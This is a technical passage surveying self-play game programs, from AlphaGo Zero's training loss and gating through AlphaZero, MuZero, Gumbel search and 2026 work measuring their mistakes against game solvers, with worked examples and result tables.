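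| Move | Probability P | Average value Q | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

For move B, the bonus is 1.5 × 0.3 × √15 / 5 = 0.35, so its score is 0.65 and the search tries it next. The network gave A a higher prior probability, but B has had a higher average value in the simulations so far. If the average values didn't change, the search would try B seven times in a row before returning to A. By then B would have 11 visits and its bonus would be down to 0.18.

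If the averages stayed the same, the moves would have about 32, 64 and 4 visits after 100 simulations. Dividing by 100 gives 0.32, 0.64 and 0.04, which is the training target for the policy. The network had assigned these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so training will raise B's probability and lower A's.

The target depends heavily on the number of simulations. If the search had stopped after 15, it would have been 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Training on those numbers would have raised the network's probability for A even further, although the search had already found B to be better. Visit counts start close to the network's probabilities and move away from them only as simulations accumulate. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations for every move in its training games.

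Visit counts have an advantage over average values as a guide to the best move. A single mistaken evaluation can give a move with one visit a high average, but a move collects many visits only if it continues to look good as the search examines the replies.

### The loss, term by term

When a training game ends, the program stores each position with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

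l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network estimated 0.15 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72. The target is always the game's result, never the search's own value for the position. This ties AlphaGo Zero's value estimates to the outcomes of games, a connection that Samuel's program lacked.

The second term compares the network's probabilities with those of the search, summed over all moves. In the example, it is −0.32 log 0.6 − 0.64 log 0.3 − 0.04 log 0.1 = 1.03. It would fall to 0.78 if the network matched the search exactly. It can't reach zero because the search divided its visits among several moves. The network turns a raw score for each move into a probability, and a gradient step changes each raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the network's. This difference is 0.34 for B, −0.28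 for A and −0.06 for C, so the step raises B's score and lowers the other two.

The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a constant c of 0.0001 (not the c in the PUCT rule). This term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorize individual games.

Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as approximate policy iteration, with search used for both policy improvement and policy evaluation. Search improves the policy because its visit counts usually favour stronger moves than the network's probabilities do. It also helps evaluate the improved policy, because both players use search in the games whose results train the value prediction. The network therefore learns to predict who would win if both sides searched, whereas the 2016 value network predicted who would win if both played without looking ahead. Play with search is closer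 to correct play and to the situation in which the program uses the prediction.

To save time, a player in most training games could resign when its search value fell below a threshold. When it did, the program's own judgement decided the result, so a position that it wrongly thought lost would enter the training data as a real loss. Silver and colleagues turned resignation off in 10 per cent of games and used those games to set the threshold so that fewer than 5 per cent of resignations were in games the player could have won.

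### Keeping the games varied

Self-play can become repetitive in games without dice, such as Go, as KnightCap's had in chess. AlphaGo Zero used randomness both inside the search and in the choice of moves.

Before each search, the program mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, with a weight of 0.75 on the network and 0.25 on the noise. It drew the noise from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. With the setting for Go, most of the noise goes to a few moves. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise happens to be 0.2, the search uses 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.051, which makes the bonus for that move about 50 times as large as it would be without noise. The search then tries the move and soon stops exploring it if the results are bad. If they are good, the search visits the move more often,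 and training raises its probability in later games. Anthony and colleagues hadn't needed such noise in Hex, since their selection rule tried every move at the root at least once.

The second source of randomness is a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each visit count to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the first 30 moves of a training game τ was 1, so a move with 32 per cent of the visits had a 32 per cent chance of being played. With τ at 0.5, visits of 32, 64 and 4 would give probabilities of about 0.20, 0.80 and 0.003. After move 30, the program reduced τ almost to zero, so it always played the move with the most visits. The openings therefore varied from game to game, but the later moves were as strong as possible, so the final result was a better guide to who had been ahead.

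### The gate

Training can make a network worse, and a worse network produces worse targets. AlphaGo Zero therefore tested each new network before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the current network played 400 games against the best network so far, each using 1,600 simulations per move. If the current network won more than 55 per cent of the games, it replaced the best network and played the next training games. Otherwise, the old network kept supplying the games while training continued.

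The margin makes it less likely that a network passes by luck. Over 400 games between equal players, chance typically moves the score by about 2.5 percentage points, so a network that was no better than its opponent would pass only about once in 50 attempts.

Samuel had used a similar test, in which Beta copied Alpha's polynomial after Alpha won. At first the test was a single game, which an Alpha no stronger than Beta would win half the time. The test also controlled only the polynomial used by Beta, the opponent. Alpha's targets came from its own polynomial whether it was winning or losing, so if Alpha got worse, its targets did too. In AlphaGo Zero, the network that had passed the test ran the searches and played both sides, so a network that failed never produced targets.

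The test took a lot of computation. If all 700 checkpoints in the shorter of DeepMind's two training runs went through it, they played 280,000 test games, about 6 per cent as many as the run's training games. Anthony and colleagues didn't have the computing power for a test on that scale, and did not find one necessary.

### Three days and forty days

Both of DeepMind's runs began with random weights.

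| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks in the network | 20 | 40 |
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps, each on 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |

The program drew its training positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After three hours it played like a human beginner, concentrating on capturing stones. It later discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and eventually preferred variations that were new to them. It learned surprisingly late about ladders, which are chases that can run across the entire board and are among the first things human beginners learn. A ladder is easy to follow one move at a time, but it is hard to judge at a glance because its outcome may depend on a stone a dozen or more moves away.

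The shorter run overtook the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 36 hours. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two programs against each other under the time limits used in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, while the older program used 48.

Silver and colleagues gave the program the rules, a scoring method and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board produces an equivalent position. They even left out a standard restriction in earlier Go programs, which stopped players from filling in the empty points that keep their own stones alive. But they had tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, so the published run benefited from some earlier experience.

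### Learning from people instead

Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games between strong amateurs to find out what human games would have contributed. They then tested it and the self-taught networks on professional games that none of the networks had been trained on.

| | Human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
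| Squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught networks did, but was worse at predicting who would win. When used to guide a search, the human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours of training. Agreement with human experts, which Samuel used to evaluate his signature tables, is therefore a poor measure of strength once a program plays better than the experts.

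This comparison doesn't show whether human games are a useful starting point. AlphaGo Master is a closer test, because it used the same learning method and network architecture as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It also kept AlphaGo's hand-made features and rollouts. In January 2017, Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero, after its 40-day run, beat Master by 89 games to 11, but the two systems differed in too many ways to attribute Master's defeat to its human start.

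### What search still adds

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament where it played without using search, choosing the move it gave the highest probability. The other programs had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 3,144 |
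| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 Elo points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui using search. Training had taught the network to choose many of the good moves that would otherwise take search to find.

Yet search with the same network added another 2,130 points. Taken literally, this means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, although ratings are unreliable across so wide a gap. Search had added far less in Hex, but those games used smaller boards and shorter searches. Each pair of Hex players also started from every legal first move, and many of these moves practically decide the game, which narrows the measured difference between players.

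In Go, the expert was still far better than the apprentice after 40 days, so the loop may not have run out of things to learn. Either the network could have learned more from the expert with further training or a larger size, or a search can work out things that a single pass through such a network cannot. The tournament doesn't show which explanation is right.

### AlphaZero

Two months after AlphaGo Zero was published, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. Shogi resembles chess, but a player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Plaat puts the number of possible positions at about 10^71 for shogi and 10^47 for chess.

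It wasn't obvious that AlphaGo Zero's method would work for chess. Its network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board, which suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point and depend on neighbouring stones. Chess suits this design less well, because a pawn can move two squares only from its starting row and a queen can attack from the other side of the board. Traditional MCTS programs had also been much weaker at chess than programs using alpha-beta search.

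AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's architecture, search and loss, but differed in a few respects. It trained a separate network for each game.

- The result z could also be 0, for a draw, so the network estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning.
- It made no use of symmetry. AlphaGo Zero had turned every training position into eight by rotation and reflection, but a chess position has no such equivalents.
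- It had no gate. A single network trained continuously, and the latest version always played the next games.
- It used 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero.
- It used the same search settings for all three games, except that it scaled the root noise to the usual number of legal moves.

AlphaZero's policy output for chess covered 4,672 combinations of a starting square and a type of move, and the program set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The program had no opening book, endgame database or table of piece values.

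AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and 24 million of shogi in twelve by running them in parallel on 5,000 TPUs. The chess games would have taken about five years on a single TPU.

In the final version of the study, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship, after four hours of training. It overtook Elmo, the 2017 world computer champion at shogi, after two. Repeated training runs gave similar results. In full matches, AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against Elmo. It also won 61 per cent of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, so removing the gate and the symmetries had done no obvious harm, although each of AlphaZero's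 training steps used twice as many positions.

Silver and colleagues suggest why MCTS suits a neural network, whose evaluations sometimes contain large errors. Minimax passes a single leaf's score up to the root, and that leaf may be the one with the biggest error. MCTS averages over many leaves, so the errors tend to cancel. This explanation is plausible and fits Coulom's finding that averages are safer than maxima when each estimate is noisy, but they didn't test it by running the same network in an alpha-beta search.

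Chess players were struck by how readily AlphaZero gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) note that it seemed to place less value on material than other programs did. Samuel's program couldn't have learned to play this way, because its scores were tied to piece advantage rather than to the result of the game, as AlphaZero's were.

### Two matches with Stockfish

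In the first match, published in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Many chess programmers objected to the conditions. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers quoted several complaints from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors.

- Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into recognizing critical moments and spending extra time on them, and a fixed minute made that useless.
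- Stockfish ran on 64 parallel threads, far more than anyone had properly tested, and had much too little memory for storing positions it had already searched.
- The version was a year old.
- The "four hours" of learning was highly misleading, given the hardware involved.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported that the researcher José Camacho Collados also found the time limit odd, since most competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the whole game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that he didn't give the result much credibility, because AlphaZero was in effect using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. That overstated the difference, since the thousands of chips had been used for training, and AlphaZero played the match on one machine with four TPUs.

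A year later, Silver and colleagues published a longer match that met most of the objections.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 gigabyte of memory for stored positions | 44 processor cores, as in the 2016 championship |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
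| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent of the games. AlphaZero's lead, converted to Elo points, fell from about 100 to about 50. The original conditions therefore probably exaggerated its advantage, but it still won clearly. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening book, and in games that started from the opening positions used in the 2016 championship.

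Silver and colleagues then cut AlphaZero's thinking time and left Stockfish's unchanged. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, and McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reports that Stockfish outscored it only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so with a tenth of the time AlphaZero won while examining roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. In shogi, AlphaZero won 46 per cent of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

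These ratios show how selective the search was, but they don't settle the objection about hardware, because AlphaZero does far more computation for each position. Silver and colleagues compare the speed of one of its TPUs to that of a high-end graphics card, but say the two are not directly comparable. Stockfish could not use such chips. McGourty also pointed out that Stockfish 10, released shortly before the results appeared, might have done better.

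## Learned rules and small search budgets, 2019 to 2026

AlphaZero needed the rules of each game and hundreds of simulations for every training move. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, did not need the rules because it learned its own dynamics model and searched inside it. Reducing the number of simulations was harder, because a short search can produce targets that are worse than the network's own policy. A theory published in 2020 explained what AlphaZero's targets approximate, and by 2022 a redesigned search could train a network with as few as two simulations per move.

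### Three functions in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced these uses of the rules with a network made of three functions.

- The **representation function** h turns recent observations, such as the last eight Go positions or the last 32 screen images, into an array of numbers called a hidden state.
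- The **dynamics function** g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- The **prediction function** f takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

MuZero applies h once, to the current position. Each simulation then follows the tree by the PUCT rule until it reaches an untried action, applies g to create a new hidden state, and applies f to evaluate it. The program checks the legality of moves only at the root. It could consider illegal moves deeper in the tree, but the policy soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. The search can also run past the end of a game, so training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value there.

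### Training by unrolling

To train on position 20 of a stored game, MuZero encodes that position with h and then applies g to the five moves that actually followed. The resulting hidden states should correspond to positions 21 to 25, although the network is not given those positions. At each step, the program compares its predictions with three targets: the search's visit-count probabilities at the real position, the reward received, and a value. It adds up the errors across the steps and adjusts h, g and f together, so a bad prediction for position 25 also changes how g handles the earlier moves.

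In board games the value target is the final result, as in AlphaZero. Atari games can last half an hour, so their target uses bootstrapping, which adds the discounted actual rewards from the next n steps to the search's discounted value for the state reached. If the next three rewards are 0, 10 and 0, the search's value for the state after them is 50, and the discount factor is 0.997, the target is 0.997 × 10 + 0.997³ × 50 = 59.5.

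MuZero's hidden state has no training target of its own, so the model does not have to reconstruct the screen, predict the next one or represent the true state of the game. It can ignore scenery that doesn't affect rewards, values or good choices, whereas earlier models used much of their capacity on such details.

### Results on board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, using a somewhat smaller network for each evaluation. On 57 Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with programs that learned without a model. The scores below are medians relative to human testers.

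| Program | Frames of experience | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% |

Reanalyze is a version that searches old positions again with the latest network to obtain fresh targets, and so learns more from each frame.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a similar network on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without search. This network learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score, so the search targets probably helped.

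Longer searches during play helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, its play kept improving up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times the search length used in training, and it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations.

### What the search contributes

MuZero uses search to compute learning targets, to choose moves during training and to choose moves in the final test. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied these three uses separately on eight tasks, including two Atari games, three simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9 by 9 board. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

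| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (targets from one step of look-ahead) | 46.7 |
| Targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing training moves only | 66.7 |
| Targets and training moves | 90.3 |
| Targets, training moves and the final test | 100 |

Search therefore helped during training by supplying better targets and by leading the program into more useful situations. Searching during the final test helped less, except in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the program swings up a jointed pendulum.

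Limiting the search tree to two steps made little difference in most tasks, and gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues note that many popular test environments may not demand much reasoning. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) support this caution in *Muesli* by matching MuZero's Atari results without deep search. Similarly, in *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control*, Springenberg, Heess and colleagues (2020) found that in simulated robot control, a method without a model learned from less data when it made more training updates. They concluded that some of the benefit usually credited to a model came from extra computation.

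Hamrick and colleagues then replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator instead of the learned model. The value function had been trained on situations from the program's own play and was unreliable elsewhere, so a search that chose the highest value often chose an overestimate. TreeStrap had avoided this problem in chess by training on the unlikely positions inside its search trees.

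### How far the learned model can be trusted

A model like MuZero's is value equivalent if it predicts the right values, whatever its hidden states look like. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a modest smoothness assumption, that minimizing a variant of MuZero's loss also minimizes a value-equivalence error for the policy that collected the training data. The proof covers only that policy, but a search must also evaluate other policies to find a better one.

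In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how the accuracy of MuZero's learned model changes when actions depart from the agent's own policy. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the environment's actual rewards.

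Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with each further step, even for the program's own policy. They were also larger for action sequences the program was unlikely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. Searching deeper won't help if the model's predictions don't show that a policy is better.

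To test the model with less help from the rest of the program, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random simulated play inside the model and gave all actions equal prior probability. This search had some success in the pole task but failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. When they restored the learned policy to guide the search, it beat the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than it did with the true dynamics. It did not beat the policy in Breakout.

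In MuZero, the policy therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. This makes the results easier to reconcile with MuZero's success in Go, where both the policy and the value network guided the search and MuZero had far more training.

### What visit counts approximate

AlphaZero's designers had chosen the PUCT rule by hand, and it wasn't clear why visit counts made good targets. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the counts approximate the policy y that maximizes

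Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the average value of a move chosen according to y, using the search's values Q. It is largest when y puts all its probability on the move with the highest Q. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the network's policy π. It is zero when the two are equal and grows without limit as y's probability approaches zero for any move to which π gives some probability.

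The strength of this penalty is λ = c√N / (M + N), where c is the constant from the PUCT rule, N is the number of simulations and M is the number of moves. As N grows, λ shrinks roughly like 1/√N, so the solution depends more on the search results and less on the network's initial prediction.

The exact solution is y(a) = λπ(a) / (α − Q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The earlier three-move AlphaGo Zero example had network probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for moves A, B and C, average values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0, and c = 1.5. If the average values stay fixed, the solution and the visit counts compare as follows.

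| Simulations | λ | Exact solution for A, B, C | Share of visits for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.32 | 0.47, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.33, 0.64, 0.04 | 0.32, 0.64, 0.04 |

After 100 simulations, the exact solution and the visit counts are almost the same. After 15, the exact solution has already moved a lot of probability to B, while the visit counts still favour A.

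The objective also explains why search targets help. Choosing y = π incurs no penalty and scores the average value of the network's own policy. The best y must score at least as much after subtracting its penalty, so the network trains towards a policy whose average value, by the search's estimates, is at least as high as its own. The penalty also discourages large changes based on a few simulations.

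This argument applies to visit counts only when they are close to the solution. Grill and colleagues show that, if the solution stays fixed, no move's share of visits differs from its share in the solution by more than (M − 1) / (M + N), where M is the number of moves and N is the number of simulations. The bound is 0.02 for three moves and 100 simulations, but 0.88 for the 362 moves of full-size Go and 50 simulations, which guarantees almost nothing.

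Grill and colleagues replaced visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero. On Ms. Pacman, the new version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move and about as well from about 24 upwards. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the solution as the training target, but with 50 it came from using the solution to choose moves inside the tree, where many states still have few visits.

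### Fewer simulations than moves

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how badly a short search can go wrong. Of three possible moves, A and B lose (value 0) and C wins (value 1). The network gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its policy wins 20 per cent of the time. The program can run two simulations.

Without root noise, AlphaZero's rule tries A first because it has the highest probability. A's bonus then halves, so the rule tries B. Both moves lose, and the search ends. The visit counts give a training target of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for the third move, which is the only one that wins. Training on this target teaches the network to avoid the winning move, even though the search evaluated A and B correctly.

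AlphaZero's root noise would sometimes lead the search to C, but it can also steer it away from good moves, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

### Sampling moves with Gumbel numbers

Danihelka and colleagues built Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, which choose at random which moves to examine. For each move, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the move's logit, the raw score from which the network computes the move's probability. The move with the highest total is a random draw from the network's policy. Taking the n moves with the highest totals is equivalent to sampling n moves from the policy without replacement.

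The program searches these moves and plays the one with the highest

g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a))

where q is the value the search found and σ is any increasing function. The Gumbel numbers must be the same ones as before.

In the example, the logits can be −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61, the logarithms of the probabilities. If the Gumbel numbers are 0.2, −0.3 and 1.5, the totals are −0.49, −1.50 and −0.11. The program examines C and A, finds that C wins, and plays it. Over many draws, C is among the two candidates 49 per cent of the time. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the program therefore wins that often, up from 20 per cent.

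Without the σ term, the program would play the move with the highest g + logit, which is an ordinary sample from the network's policy. Adding σ(q) can change that choice only to a move with a higher value. This holds for every sample of g, so the average result can't be worse than the policy's.

### Halving the candidates

When there are more simulations than candidates, the program needs a rule for dividing them. Because only the final choice matters at the root, Danihelka and colleagues replace PUCT there with Sequential Halving, which gives each candidate the same number of simulations, discards the worse half and repeats with the rest. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies Gumbel AlphaZero to chemical engineering, divides 200 simulations among 16 candidates in this way.

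| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 |

The two finalists receive 49 simulations each. The program compares candidates by the same total as before, but uses the search's average values instead of exact ones. In Danihelka and colleagues' version, σ multiplies the values by a factor that grows with the number of visits, so the network's original preferences gradually count for less.

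### Completed values as targets

Equal visits in each round make visit counts useless as a training target. Training the network only to choose the winning candidate would discard the search's results for the others, so Danihelka and colleagues give every move a "completed" value. Visited moves keep their search values, and every other move receives the average value of the network's policy in that position. The new target multiplies each move's old probability by e^σ(value) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

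Suppose the search in the example again tried only A and B. The policy's average value is 0.2, so the completed values of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.2. If σ multiplies values by 5, the target probabilities become 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40. The probability of C doubles, although the search never tried it, because A and B were worse than average. AlphaZero's target from the same two simulations reduced the probability of C to zero.

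### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume that the program has the correct value of every move it visits and, for the completed target, the policy's average value as well. In practice, the program estimates that average from its value network and the visited moves. If the value network wrongly rated C as a loss in the example, searching C would not reveal that it wins. In Gumbel MuZero, errors in the learned dynamics add to those in the value function.

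The guarantee also covers the policy that the search returns, which the network only approximates after training. The new method therefore stops the search from making a policy worse when the values are correct, but it does not restore the full guarantee of policy iteration.

Danihelka and colleagues' Atari experiments show why the network's original preferences remain useful when values are uncertain. In Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show the full state of the game, the program scored worse when they made σ so large that the search values outweighed the logits.

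### Learning from two simulations

Danihelka and colleagues trained programs to play Go on a 9 by 9 board using 2 to 200 simulations per move, then tested them all with 800. MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. On Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2.

The advantage mostly disappeared with larger budgets, as the theory predicts. At 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on the full Go board, and Gumbel AlphaZero performed about as well as AlphaZero in chess. The new search is therefore most useful when simulations take a lot of computation or there are many possible moves. Researchers still use it for this reason, for example in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other successors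 to MuZero that deal with different limits: Stochastic MuZero for environments with chance events, Sampled MuZero for very large sets of actions, and EfficientZero for learning from little data.

### Parallel search and uncertain values in 2026

Graphics processors can evaluate many positions at once, but MCTS chooses each simulation using the results of earlier ones. If several simulations start together under the PUCT rule, they all follow the same path and receive the same evaluation from the network. The usual remedy is to treat simulations in progress as if they had already returned a result, often a loss, so that the next one takes a different path. However, simulations must then wait for one another at shared positions, and the visit counts no longer approximate an improved policy.

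In 2026, Oren and colleagues developed Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search, which chooses paths by sampling at random from the improved policy at each position in the tree. Grill and colleagues had already tested this kind of sampling for single simulations. Sampling lets the program start many paths, called particles, independently. The program makes its choices somewhat more random than the improved policy to reduce duplicate paths, then weights the results to correct for this.

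Some particles still reach the same position. If three of four equally weighted particles do, the program merges them, leaving weights of 0.75 and 0.25. It then counts the batch as 1 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6 visits instead of 4, because repeating an evaluation adds no information. Another correction reduces the weight of a path whose last move proves disastrous, since the player could avoid that move.

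With the same number of particles and search rounds, the method matched or outperformed the usual remedies in board games, single-player games, simulated control and Sokoban played by a language model. It was also much faster on graphics processors as the number of particles grew.

The benefit for training was less clear. With four particles, AlphaZero learned more from each game position than with the Gumbel search, but it also evaluated four times as many paths. When Oren and colleagues cut the number of training targets to a quarter to compensate, the two searches performed similarly. The new method is more useful in play, when there is only one position to search, because a program in training can use parallel hardware just as well by searching many positions at once.

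Its theoretical results assume exact dynamics and independent evaluations whose errors average to zero, which neural networks don't provide. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, address part of this problem by giving uncertain values less influence on the policy. They multiply each move's estimated advantage over the policy's average by τ² / (τ² + s²), where s² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is the variance they expect among true advantages. This factor is one half when the two variances are equal and one quarter when the error variance is three times as large.

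Adding this adjustment to Gumbel AlphaZero improved its overall performance in 9 by 9 Go and chess. The calculation still assumes that overestimates are as likely as underestimates, so it doesn't correct for a value network that consistently overrates a certain kind of position.

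## How close the loop comes to correct play, 2022 to 2026

Matches show which of two programs is stronger, but not how often either makes mistakes. In a small game, researchers can count the mistakes with a solver, which computes the true result of any position. Go is too large to solve, so researchers have trained opponents to find mistakes in the best Go programs. Both methods have exposed serious errors in programs trained by AlphaZero's method.

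### Checking every move

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Connect Four and Chomp, then compared their moves with a solver's. In Connect Four, players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright grid, and the first to line up four wins. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top left square loses.

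For each game and board, the programs from three training runs played a total of 60 test games against themselves. Kong and colleagues also tested the programs on a few dozen positions reached by random moves. They then repeated the training with an extra loss term that rewarded the policy network for preferring the solver's best moves, leaving the search and the value targets unchanged.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Moves matching the solver | Matches in random positions |
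|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play alone | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 59% |
| Connect Four | With solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play alone | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play alone | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 83% |

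With self-play alone, the Chomp programs got the first move wrong in every game. In Connect Four, the program averaged less than one correct move before its first mistake. In one published game it opened in the sixth column, which turns a won game into a lost one. The Connect Four figures slightly overstate the program's errors, because the solver also counts a winning move as a mistake if another move wins faster.

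These training runs were small, with 14,000 games for Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board, whereas AlphaZero had played 44 million games of chess. The results therefore show what short runs miss, and longer runs might do better.

The solver's moves almost completely fixed play in Chomp but only partly fixed it in Connect Four, where they delayed the first mistake to about the sixth ply. The program that played 10 by 11 Chomp perfectly from the opening position still chose wrong moves in 6 of 35 random positions. Correct play never reaches most of those positions, so the program had little need to learn them.

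Kong and colleagues also found the kind of errors that would make AlphaZero's value targets wrong. In 117 of 814 Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage. Training would count such a position as a win for that player. The proportion was slightly higher with the solver's moves, at 17 per cent instead of 14.

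### Games that depend on parity

On square Chomp boards, self-play alone was enough for the program to match the solver in the published games. The first player can win on these boards with a simple strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, leaving one row and one column of equal length, and then copy each move the opponent makes in one onto the other. Other rectangular boards have no comparably simple strategy.

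Chomp is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in every position. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that such games are especially hard for AlphaZero's method, and use Nim to explain why. Nim players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If both sides play correctly, the player to move loses exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column.

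Heaps of 1, 4 and 5 are 001, 100 and 101 in binary. The left and right columns each contain two ones and the middle column has none, so the player to move loses against correct play. Removing one counter from the largest heap leaves 1, 4 and 4, a position the next player can win.

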